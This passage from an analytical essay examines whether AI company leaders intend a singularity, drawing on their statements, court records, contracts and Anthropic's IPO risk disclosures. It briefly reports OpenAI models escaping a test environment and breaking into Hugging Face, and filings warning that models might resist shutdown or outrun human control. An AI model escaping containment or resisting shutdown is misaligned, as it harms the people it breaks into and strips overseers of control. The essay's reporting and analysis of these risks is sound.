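|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | June 2025, personal blog | "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" | Description |
| Altman | Same essay | "Before anything else, we are a superintelligence research company" | Close to an aim |
| Musk | January 2026, *Moonshots* podcast | "We have entered the technological singularity" | Description |
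| Musk | 31 January 2026, post on X | "Just the very early stages of the singularity" | Description |
| Hassabis | 19 May 2026, Google's developer conference | "We're at the foothills of the singularity" | Description, with a forecast implied |
| Altman | July 2026, *Relentless* podcast | "We are now, like, in the singularity" | Description |
| Altman | Same interview | "I've been waiting for this my whole life" | Desire |
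| Musk | July 2026, post on X | "We are in the Singularity" | Description |

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman expected AI systems that could produce novel insights in 2026 and perhaps robots able to do real-world tasks in 2027. He wrote that researchers were already using AI to speed up AI research, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he conceded that this differed from a system rewriting its own code unaided. He described a gradual singularity in which "wonders become routine" and people in the 2030s still love their families and swim in lakes. If the singularity is a smooth exponential curve, as Altman suggested, it is closer to Kurzweil's accelerating change than to Good's intelligence explosion, and no single company could cause it.

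Two sentences near the end of the essay come closer to stating an aim. In one, Altman wrote that "we" are building a brain for the world, and specified that he meant the whole industry. In the other, he called OpenAI a superintelligence research company. In January 2025 he had already written that OpenAI was beginning to turn its aim beyond AGI, to "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". Altman was writing as chief executive about what the company does, so these sentences are better evidence of its aims than his remarks about the state of the world. They put OpenAI at or near step 2, even though its charter names only AGI, but they do not make a singularity the goal.

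Musk made his January claim on a podcast with Peter Diamandis, the co-founder of Singularity University. According to LaPresse (2026), he compared the singularity to an event horizon, a point of no return, and in the same interview called Tesla's humanoid robot the most important product ever. At the end of the month he used the word "singularity" about Moltbook, a new social network where AI agents post messages to one another. Ma (2026), in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*, cautioned that people may have written or prompted some of its most sensational posts. Musk's remarks about the singularity described events, not his company's plans, so even someone who wanted to close xAI could have agreed with them.

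Demis Hassabis, who was then running Google DeepMind, closed more than two hours of product announcements with his line about the foothills of the singularity. He told the reporter Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, that he and his colleagues had "debated it back and forth" beforehand. He explained that by the singularity he meant "the era that we're in". Nobody can aim to bring about an era that has already begun, so the line does not state such an aim, even though the image of foothills suggests a mountain that people mean to climb. At Stanford, he predicted that in ten years people would realise they had been standing in the foothills. The summary by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) also reports his worry about a "race to the bottom" among AI laboratories and his call for regulation.

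Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, avoids the word "singularity", and Axios reports that he prefers "the AI exponential". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a tree-like creature who takes a day to say hello. He was describing change too fast for governments to follow, which is a large part of what other people mean by a singularity.

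His colleague Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has been more explicit. In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) wrote that people might soon build an AI able to develop its own successor, starting a process that would "utterly transform the economy and the broader world". He added that the continued success of "our endeavor" makes this more likely. "Our" could refer to Anthropic or to the whole field, but in both cases Clark linked his own work to recursive self-improvement. That is good evidence of foresight, and better evidence about Anthropic than a remark that the singularity has started would be.

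### Waiting for a singularity

Altman said that he had been waiting for this his whole life and called it "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world". He has shown more plainly than any other head of a leading AI company that he wants a singularity, at least the gentle kind he has in mind.

However, people want many things that they do nothing to cause. An amateur astronomer can wait a lifetime for a comet without affecting whether it arrives. Bratman associates intention with planning and persistence, and "waiting" is an odd word for those.

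Another remark from the same interview is better evidence of intention. Altman recalled that ten years earlier he and his colleagues had talked about superintelligent AI over lunch without expecting to see it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that he was now thinking about "the next thing" for the first time in more than a decade. People usually ask what comes next when they are finishing a project, so Altman seems to have regarded superintelligence as his project, not just something he hoped to witness.

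Altman's desire also helps to interpret what he does. If OpenAI automated its research but progress then levelled off, a leader who had waited all his life for the acceleration would probably look for ways to restart it. But OpenAI doesn't necessarily share this desire, which becomes a company aim only if the people who control its money adopt it.

### The case that it is promotion

Many critics think leaders talk about a singularity mainly to attract investors and researchers. Musk gave his January interview as xAI closed a $20 billion funding round. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that outlandish claims are practically part of a chief executive's job.

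The electric vehicle site Electrek (2026) links Musk's claims to Tesla's falling sales and lists his earlier predictions. In 2023 he said that Tesla had figured out some aspects of AGI. In 2024 he predicted AGI by 2025, and when it did not come he moved the date to 2026. Both a promoter and an incurable optimist would do this, so the missed dates do not show whether Musk believes what he says.

Altman's essay met similar suspicion. Kahn (2025) reported in *Past the event horizon?* that some readers accused Altman of shameless hype. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi suspected that Altman was instead reassuring people that wonders were coming and any harm could be fixed, so that nobody would regulate OpenAI. A gentle singularity is a convenient forecast for a company that needs to excite investors without alarming governments. Zvi also complained that Altman had not explained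 how to carry out either part of his plan, which was to solve the alignment problem and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available.

Critics also object that the speakers don't define "singularity". Marcus tried several definitions and found that none fitted, because people can still switch AI off, have not merged with it, and can still see some way into the future. He also applied Good's standard of a machine far beyond any person, using ten expert-level tasks from a bet he had made with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. By his count, current AI could do no more than two. That was a fair reply to the claim that AI had surpassed people at everything, but it understates how far AI had come. At about the same time, Axios reported OpenAI's claim that its Astra model had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

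In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter used Vinge's definition and argued that a singularity requires AI that exceeds human intelligence and repeatedly improves itself, and that today's systems do neither. Days before Altman's interview, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Riemer and Peter pointed out that the models learned nothing from the episode, because their parameters (the numbers that determine how they behave) are fixed once training ends. They also doubted that human and machine intelligence lie on a single scale, since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do.

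Recursive self-improvement does not require any single model to change itself, so the point about fixed parameters is weaker than it seems. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that AI research was still below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration in September 2026, which is a better reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion had begun by July.

Altman and Musk may therefore have been wrong, at least on the stricter definitions. But they could still have believed what they said, so critics need evidence of their motives to show that the remarks were promotion.

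In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) distinguishes this kind of promotion, which he calls "deep hype", from ordinary hype. Ordinary hype about a product fades if the product disappoints, but deep hype promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time, so nothing that happens now can prove it wrong. Nobody agrees on what AGI is, what it will be for, when it will arrive or how it will make money, and he argues that this vagueness keeps investors interested. In September 2024, for example, Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, which could mean about five years or well over ten. Belsunces Gonçalves also cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had set at least $100 billion in profits as a benchmark for AGI.

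Fear, like hope, can sustain deep hype. Company leaders who warn that AGI might destroy humanity are also telling investors that AGI will be extremely powerful and that they know how to build it. Quartz read Amodei's January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI partly this way, as a "positioning statement" for Anthropic.

The theory explains why vague promises last, but it cannot explain all the leaders' claims, because some were specific enough that they could have been proved wrong. Altman wrote in June 2025 that systems that can figure out novel insights would probably arrive in 2026, and AI's mathematical discoveries that year bore out his prediction. Belsunces Gonçalves based his argument on selected statements by AI leaders and did not compare promotion with other explanations for them.

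A goal that began as promotion can also become real. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) describes a "goal lottery", in which researchers adopt a goal because of luck or incentives rather than its scientific or social merit. If a company announces superintelligence as a goal to please investors, and then hires a thousand people to build it, superintelligence is one of its aims whatever the original motive.

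### Remarks that cost the speaker something

If the leaders' talk of a singularity were only promotion, it should cluster around product launches and funding rounds and stop when it works against their interests. The timing fits in several cases. Musk spoke during a funding round, and Hassabis spoke at a product show. But leaders can promote AI without predicting a singularity. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to most of the industry, has dismissed the idea.

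Promotion explains Altman's July remark less well. Some people did call the Hugging Face break-in a marketing stunt. But when a chief executive's models have just attacked another company, announcing that the singularity has arrived gives regulators a reason to intervene, so a cautious publicist would have advised against it.

Altman also said things investors would not want to hear. On the podcast *Invest Like the Best*, he said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to strengthen its defences. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that he also said the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training.

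OpenAI's leaders had softened one of their boldest goals a month earlier. In October 2025 the company had said that it wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote only that by then AI systems might do "a significant fraction" of the research alongside OpenAI's own staff. The Decoder pointed out the change and left open whether the reasons were technical or social. Leaders interested only in promotion would be reluctant to lower a promise, but the public worries about losing jobs, so the milder wording may have done OpenAI very little harm. By September the company was again saying that it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

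Stopping work is better evidence of belief than any of these statements, because even a warning can be an advertisement. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, at what the company called a "real competitive cost". Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that, according to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, the company also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects and moved the engineers to security. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Both companies benefit from a reputation for safety, but these were large sacrifices to make for one if their leaders did not believe the danger was real.

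Promotion therefore explains the leaders' choice of words, and many of the occasions on which they speak, better than it explains the pauses. The leaders could also believe what they are promoting. If Altman thinks superintelligence is close, he has good reason to tell investors, because he is asking them to pay for it.

### The case that it is belief

Other critics take the leaders' beliefs seriously and find them alarming. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue this in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists, for example, hope to enhance people beyond their present limits, while longtermists believe the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions.

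Engineers can test a bridge or a medical program because they know what it is supposed to do, but Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can specify a full set of tests for an AGI, which is supposed to do nearly everything. They think so many people still treat building one as an obvious goal because the seven movements promise a utopia that AGI would make possible. They trace the movements' hope of creating superior beings to the eugenics movement of the early twentieth century, and argue that talk of safety and benefiting humanity helps AI companies avoid accountability.

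Gebru and Torres draw their evidence from the history of these ideas, from people who belonged to several of the movements, and from the laboratories' funding. Belsunces Gonçalves cites them when describing OpenAI's early backers, who included Musk and the venture capitalist Peter Thiel. He adds that Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, was an early transhumanist. The strongest example for Gebru and Torres's case is the Singularity Institute, which set out to build a seed AI for openly singularitarian reasons.

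Critics reply that the philosophies in the bundle are much less closely connected than the acronym suggests. Ozy Brennan objected in the magazine *Asterisk* that Gebru and Torres treat different philosophies as one movement and take thought experiments out of context. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes compared the idea to a conspiracy theory because it joins groups whose principles conflict. Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist website LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist.

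Shared ideas, friends or donors do not prove a shared aim. Yudkowsky and Goertzel both worked at the Singularity Institute and both wanted a singularity. Yudkowsky now wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, whereas Goertzel opposes regulating AGI and is still trying to build it. Singularitarian beliefs make people more likely to think that superintelligence matters a great deal, but those people may try to build, delay or ban it.

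However, Gebru and Torres do not need everyone in the bundle to agree. Their argument would still have force if these beliefs explained why a few founders chose AGI when it looked like a poor investment. That is plausible for OpenAI, which started in 2015 as a nonprofit with nothing to sell, but much less so for Alibaba, SoftBank and Meta, which began talking about superintelligence after AI had become extremely profitable for some of its suppliers. Even for OpenAI, the best evidence would be a record of someone choosing AGI over another project and giving a singularitarian reason. Private emails and sworn testimony are more likely to contain one than a list of who knew whom.

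### The 2026 calls for restraint

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of ...". By early August it had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison (2026), including those of Amodei, Clark, Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi (2026) reproduced a count made when the letter had about 1,100 signatures. It estimated, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, that 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind had signed. Zvi also noted that senior people were much more likely to sign.

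*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories wanted governments to have the means to slow AI development if it ever became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. Their stated worry was that AI would speed up its own development while companies were under intense pressure to compete. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed, so if a runaway acceleration does occur, neither company will be able to say that its leaders had not considered the possibility.

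In September Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More* reports that in November Amodei proposed laws requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight of advanced AI. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, but he opposed a general pause. The wait would slow recursive self-improvement without stopping it, which suggests that his company did not aim to stop it.

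Altman and Brockman went further in a post on OpenAI's blog on 30 November, proposing limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, because even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Developers would also have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future.

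Altman admitted this was not a natural position for him to be excited about. He and Brockman also rejected gradually handing control to AI, and he said he did not want to be "a Labrador", meaning a creature that no longer makes its own decisions. Four months earlier he had called the singularity awesome. The two views are compatible if he wants discoveries and wealth but not the loss of control that most people associate with the singularity.

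### Whether a conditional aim is still an aim

An aim that depends on a condition is still an aim, unless the person expects the condition never to be met or has stopped preparing. A climber who will try for the summit only in good weather still aims to reach it, and trains, buys rope and books a flight months before seeing a forecast. Someone who promises to climb Everest once it can be done in an afternoon is not planning to climb it, because they don't expect that to become possible.

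Infobae's *Debemos garantizar que las personas sigan teniendo el control* (2026) reports that the November post called it imperative to keep developing smarter AI. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that Altman and Brockman gave their belief that AI should empower people and leave them in control as the reason both for building it and for setting limits. OpenAI therefore still aims at superintelligence, on condition that people stay in control of it.

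Criminal law treats conditional intentions similarly. Under the Model Penal Code, a conditional purpose counts unless the condition removes the harm that the law is meant to prevent. In *Holloway v. United States* (1999), the Supreme Court held that a carjacker who would seriously harm drivers only if they refused to give up their cars had the required intent. By contrast, someone who means to take a coat only if it is their own does not intend to steal.

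OpenAI's condition could mean that it aims for superintelligence but not for a singularity in the usual sense. If AI never got further ahead of people than they could understand and control, change might stay slow enough for people to follow. Building a superintelligence would still count as a singularity in Vinge's broader sense. The outcome depends largely on where the limits are and who sets them, and Altman said that the details "will matter a lot".

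The pause in September is some evidence that OpenAI will make sacrifices to keep to its condition, which the imaginary company Larkfield never had to do. But a temporary pause is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up superintelligence. Altman and Brockman complained that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. The hardest test would come if a rival ignored the limits and was about to build a superintelligence first. OpenAI could stop anyway, or it could decide that people would be safer if it got there first and raise its own limits to catch up. Raising them without better safeguards would show that OpenAI had preferred human control without treating it as a condition.

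## Court records, contracts and securities filings

Securities filings and sworn testimony carry more weight than interviews because false statements in them can have legal consequences. A chief executive who wrongly tells a podcast that the singularity has begun risks little more than ridicule. If the company made the same claim in a prospectus, the document that describes new shares to buyers, investors who lost money could sue. Witnesses who lie under oath can go to prison. Private notes and emails also carry weight, because their writers did not expect the public to read them and had less need to impress it.

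American law is especially strict about a company's first sale of shares to the public (an IPO). Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can claim damages for an untrue or misleading statement of an important fact in the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Opinions are easier to defend. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion, such as one introduced by "we believe", is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong, as long as the company sincerely held it.

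Legal risk also makes documents less revealing. Lawyers prefer vague statements of purpose because they are hard to breach. They also include long lists of risks, because shareholders cannot complain that the company hid a risk it had described. Listing a risk is no sign that the company wants it to happen. In a lawsuit, each side picks the extracts that help it. Even a private email may be written to persuade if the writer wants the recipient's money.

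### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI produced the richest collection of private documents about an AI company's aims. Musk co-founded the organisation, gave it $38 million in its early years and left in 2018. He sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, alleging that they "stole a charity" when they moved to a structure with a for-profit arm. The evidence ran to hundreds of pages of emails, text messages and meeting notes, and included Brockman's personal diaries, according to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026).

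In their early emails, Altman and Musk set out a more definite aim than OpenAI gave the public. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. A month later he proposed that their laboratory's mission be to create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, with safety as a leading requirement, and Musk agreed. When the founders announced OpenAI that December, they promised only to advance digital intelligence.

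At least these two founders therefore aimed from the start to build AGI, and to build it before anyone else. The exchange falls short of step 2 because it does not mention superintelligence or AI that improves itself. It was also partly a pitch to a rich man who feared Google, so Altman had a reason to emphasise the rivalry. Musk's fear seems to have been real, since he wrote in 2018 that OpenAI had no chance of mattering beside Google without far more money, and wanted to attach it to Tesla.

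By 2017 OpenAI's founders thought that AGI would cost billions of dollars, more than donors would give, so they discussed forming a for-profit company. Musk wanted to control it. That September, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that his terms could leave him in sole command of AGI, and that OpenAI was supposed to prevent an AGI dictatorship. In the same message they asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and whether AGI was really his main motive.

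The letter is good evidence that its writers foresaw a change on the scale that others call a singularity, though they did not use the word. They worried that AGI could make somebody a dictator, and they would hardly have worried about that if they had expected only profitable software. The letter also suggests that they wanted to influence who would hold power afterwards. It is weaker evidence that they wanted the change itself, because someone who thinks AGI is inevitable can try to build it first without welcoming it.

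Brockman's diary is the least guarded source because he wasn't writing to win anyone over. Musk's lawyers quoted entries in which Brockman asked what would take him to a billion dollars and wrote that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it without him. OpenAI replied that Musk had taken these lines out of context, and that the full record showed he had agreed to a for-profit company and demanded control of it. By the time of the trial, Brockman's stake was worth about $30 billion, according to SAN's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI*.

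Musk argued that the negotiations were the start of a plan to enrich the other founders. OpenAI's lawyers cited the same negotiations as evidence that Musk had wanted a commercial company to compete with Google and left when he could not run it. Altman testified that he felt Musk had abandoned him and his colleagues and "jeopardized the mission".

Despite this quarrel over motives, the documents consistently describe AGI as what OpenAI was trying to build. Fear of Google, a wish for control and a wish for money all gave the founders reasons to build it quickly. The documents do not establish which motive was strongest for each founder, and that may have varied from month to month.

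The court did not have to decide any of this, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late. His main claims were breach of charitable trust, which had a time limit of three years, and unjust enrichment, which had a limit of two, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The nine jurors reached their verdict on 18 May 2026 after about 90 minutes of deliberation. It was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. On the verdict form, the jurors answered only questions about the time limits, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). Musk said he would appeal to the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit.

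Each side nevertheless claimed more than the verdict supports. OpenAI's lawyer said afterwards that the organisation had been faithful to its mission, and Musk said there was no question that the defendants had stolen a charity. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that two law professors had testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit arm, but the jury never reached that issue. If Musk wins his appeal, a court may have to examine what the founders promised. Even then, it would be deciding whether they honoured their commitments to a charity, which they could have done while racing towards AGI.

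### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

OpenAI's contracts bound it, so they are better evidence than its founders' emails of what the organisation itself had decided. The operating agreement that investors signed when OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019 gave the mission as ensuring that safe AGI "is developed" and benefits all of humanity. The charter's mission sentence omits "is developed", so even opponents of AGI could adopt the charter's version but not the investors'.

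In the agreement, OpenAI also warned investors that it might be difficult to know what role money would play in a world with AGI, and that they would be wise to think of their investment as a donation. The first warning is close to Vinge's idea of a horizon beyond which the future can't be predicted. The warnings were also useful to OpenAI, since investors who had accepted them would be in a weak position to complain about poor returns.

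Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. Its agreement with OpenAI covered only technology that came before AGI, so the companies needed a way to tell when AGI had arrived. They have changed the terms several times.

| Version | How the companies would know | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board would decide, using the charter's definition | Microsoft's licences would not cover the AGI |
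| 2023, as *The Information* reported a year later | OpenAI would have systems able to earn its early investors their maximum return, about $100 billion | Microsoft would lose access to new technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI would declare AGI, and an independent panel of experts would have to confirm it | OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, which would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even those built after AGI |
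| April 2026 | AGI no longer affects the payments | OpenAI pays until 2030, up to a cap, whatever its technology achieves, and Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence until 2032 |

When two companies make large sums depend on an event, their boards and lawyers must think that it could happen while the contract is in force. The clause is therefore strong evidence that both companies took AGI seriously as early as 2019, when it was easy to dismiss as science fiction. It is much weaker evidence that they wanted it, because people also sign contracts about events they don't want, as with fire insurance.

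The clause gave each company a stake in whether OpenAI was judged to have reached AGI. OpenAI could free itself from a powerful partner by reaching AGI, or by persuading others that it had. Microsoft stood to lose access to the most valuable technology it had helped fund, so it had a reason to want a demanding definition and outsiders to judge whether OpenAI had met it. The panel that the companies agreed on in 2025 looks like a compromise. The 2025 deal also ended Microsoft's promise not to pursue AGI by itself, and about a week later Microsoft announced its superintelligence team.

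The profit test tied the word "AGI" only loosely to intelligence. A company could earn $100 billion from software that falls short of human ability in many fields, or it could build a machine that outthinks everyone and keep it off the market without meeting the test. But accountants could at least check the reported test, whereas the charter's definition would have left the companies arguing in court over what counts as "most economically valuable work".

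By April 2026 the companies had replaced the disputed event with dates. They may have done so because they thought AGI was getting closer, since an ambiguous trigger is more dangerous when one party might soon invoke it. That is at least as plausible as the explanation that they had stopped expecting AGI. Under the new terms, Microsoft and OpenAI would also still be licensing software to each other in 2032. Companies planning for a complete break in human affairs would have little use for such a provision, though they might sign it anyway in case the break never came.

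### How Anthropic describes its purpose to investors

Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) repeats the company's purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The company must balance this purpose against its shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people affected by what it does.

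That duty lets the directors turn down a profitable deal on safety grounds, as NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom* points out. But under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue a public benefit corporation for failing to strike the balance, so "humanity" cannot enforce the duty. How the company interprets its purpose in practice will depend mostly on the seven co-founders, who are to hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and on the trust that elects most of the board.

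The filing uses grander language elsewhere. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica*, the founders write to prospective shareholders that they aim to help humanity pass safely through a technological evolution and reach an age of wonders, and they invite every shareholder to join in. Saini and Wang's *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* quotes the company's belief that AI will "rapidly transform every sector of the global economy", with a greater effect than industrialisation or electricity.

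The founders' letter is the closest thing in the filing to a statement that Anthropic wants a transformation on the scale of Kurzweil's singularity. Helping people through a change differs from setting out to cause it, but the founders also describe a future they want to reach. They do not promise to build superintelligence. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* describes a prospectus as a cross between a due-diligence exercise and a sales pitch, and the letter is part of the sales pitch.

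### What Anthropic's risk warnings reveal

The risk section attracted more attention than the letter. Anthropic warned there that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that models might resist being shut down. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the section had about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing.

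Length is a poor measure of danger, however. The runner-up in the same comparison, with about 50,400 words, was Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that few people consider a threat to humanity. Companies commonly list a great many risks, according to Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida and is quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic also framed many of these dangers as threats to its business. In a passage quoted in People Matters' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, it warned that AI's contribution to AI research could take progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", which could hurt the company.

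Anthropic's risk warning about the speed of its own research became more informative as the company changed it from a possibility to a fact. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the successive versions. On 26 October the company wrote that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy. On 10 November it said it had determined that "we have met this threshold".

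Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve as much in one year as they normally would in two. Automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the gain, so a doubling that came entirely from more staff or chips would not count. The trend must also seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration if it continues. This last condition nearly describes the start of an intelligence explosion, although progress can speed up for a while without becoming self-sustaining.

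Anthropic based its determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done. The day before, it had published a safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, but outsiders cannot check the forecast behind the determination. METR, a nonprofit that had seen unpublished figures, calculated that capabilities had been improving at 1.97 times the earlier pace in the period up to July. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not yet crossed the threshold at that point.

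Lawyers may have influenced the changes. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* explains that the Securities and Exchange Commission often asks companies to support their claims or expand their warnings before an offering, although companies also revise drafts in response to new events. Either way, Anthropic had a strong incentive not to conceal a finding investors would consider important.

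After this filing, Anthropic cannot claim that it did not see an acceleration coming. The company warned that some of its own processes could become "difficult for any individual or group of humans to understand and control", which would be a singularity on the scale of one firm. Anthropic listed this as a danger, so on this evidence alone the company is at step 4, expecting to contribute to something it does not seek.

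Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who had suspected Altman of soothing regulators, goes further in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). In his reading, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or RSI, and the company says that it will lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, Anthropic intends RSI as its means of commercial survival. Companies routinely warn that they will fall behind without new technology, but a restaurant chain that said this about delivery apps would also be planning to use them. The warning therefore supports step 3, and Anthropic's spending will show how much weight to give it.

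### Anthropic's words to the public and to investors

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* covers the same subject for a general audience. It traces the company's work from people typing code in 2021, through chatbots and coding agents, to agents that delegate hours of work to other agents. The last stage, "Closing the loop", is dated "20XX?". At that stage agents might build and train new models themselves, and Anthropic warned that full recursive self-improvement could make people more likely to lose control of AI.

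The public essay covers the risks to everyone else more openly than the filing, which concentrates on regulation, reputation and lost sales. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had played down the danger to humanity to sound like a normal company. The filing is more informative about timing. The essay has a question mark, whereas the filing told investors that Anthropic had decided it had crossed a threshold for faster AI research. The two documents don't contradict each other, because the essay's last stage is more advanced than that threshold. But Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so someone who followed only the company's publicity could have missed it.

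Amodei's appeal for restraint contrasts more sharply with the purpose of the offering. In September he wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which AI models improve. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that two months later his company was seeking about $84.6 billion after fees, partly to pay for the further development of Claude. He could reply that he wants the whole industry to slow down together. Mowshowitz also reads the filing this way, as a sign that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will not limit the pace of its research unless its competitors do. The call for restraint is therefore conditional on what rivals do, and OpenAI's promise to keep people in control is also conditional.

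### Earnings calls and other filings

Listed companies also hold quarterly earnings calls for investors, where executives answer analysts' questions. The law gives a listed company's forecasts more protection than those made in an IPO. It protects them from most shareholder lawsuits if the company adds suitable warnings or the speaker did not know that the forecast was false.

According to *2027*, by the blogger The Random Archivist, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, said on the call of 28 October 2026 that AI was already helping Google to train and release models faster, and that he expected RSI to speed this up further over the next twelve months. Two weeks earlier, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had said that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill".

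The blog paraphrases Pichai, so only the transcript would show whether he was forecasting full RSI or using the term for AI that helps human researchers. If the paraphrase is fair, he told shareholders they could expect to benefit from RSI within a year, whereas Anthropic's risk section treats faster AI research as something that might go wrong. His claim is more specific than Hassabis's line about the foothills of the singularity, because investors can check within a year whether Google's releases have sped up. Neither Pichai's remark nor Hassabis's is a decision by Alphabet's board, but a chief executive who counts on RSI for the company's next products has a reason to pursue it.

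Meta describes its ambitions more cautiously to investors than to the public. In his July 2025 letter Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was in sight, while Meta warns in its annual reports that its AI projects may not succeed. On an earnings call that October, he said Meta's new data centres would put it in an ideal position if superintelligence came early. If it came later, the company would use the extra computing power for its existing business, and in the worst case it would build more slowly for a while. Meta hopes for superintelligence but has told shareholders that it can manage without it for some time, which an organisation that existed to bring about a singularity could not say.

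SoftBank does the reverse, naming superintelligence in its annual report but not in its formal mission. The difference is unsurprising, because annual reports are written for shareholders, the people most likely to welcome such an ambition.

Musk said in January 2026 that humanity had entered the singularity. SpaceX, which now owns his AI company xAI, went public that June. According to NDTV Profit, one of the most closely watched warnings in SpaceX's filing was that Musk did not give the company his full time and attention.

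OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026 but has not yet published a prospectus. Saini and Wang report that it is expected to list by early 2027. Altman said in September that it would not go public in 2026, citing concerns about AI safety. When OpenAI publishes its prospectus, it will have to describe its plans for superintelligence under the same liability that Anthropic accepted, and any claim in it that the singularity has begun would have to pass legal review.

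## What organisations do with their money, staff and models

A company's decisions about which chips to buy, whom to hire and which models to sell cost money, so they can reveal an aim that appears in none of its documents, which lawyers can tone down. These decisions can also mislead, because the same purchase often serves several aims.

### Costly choices and ordinary profit

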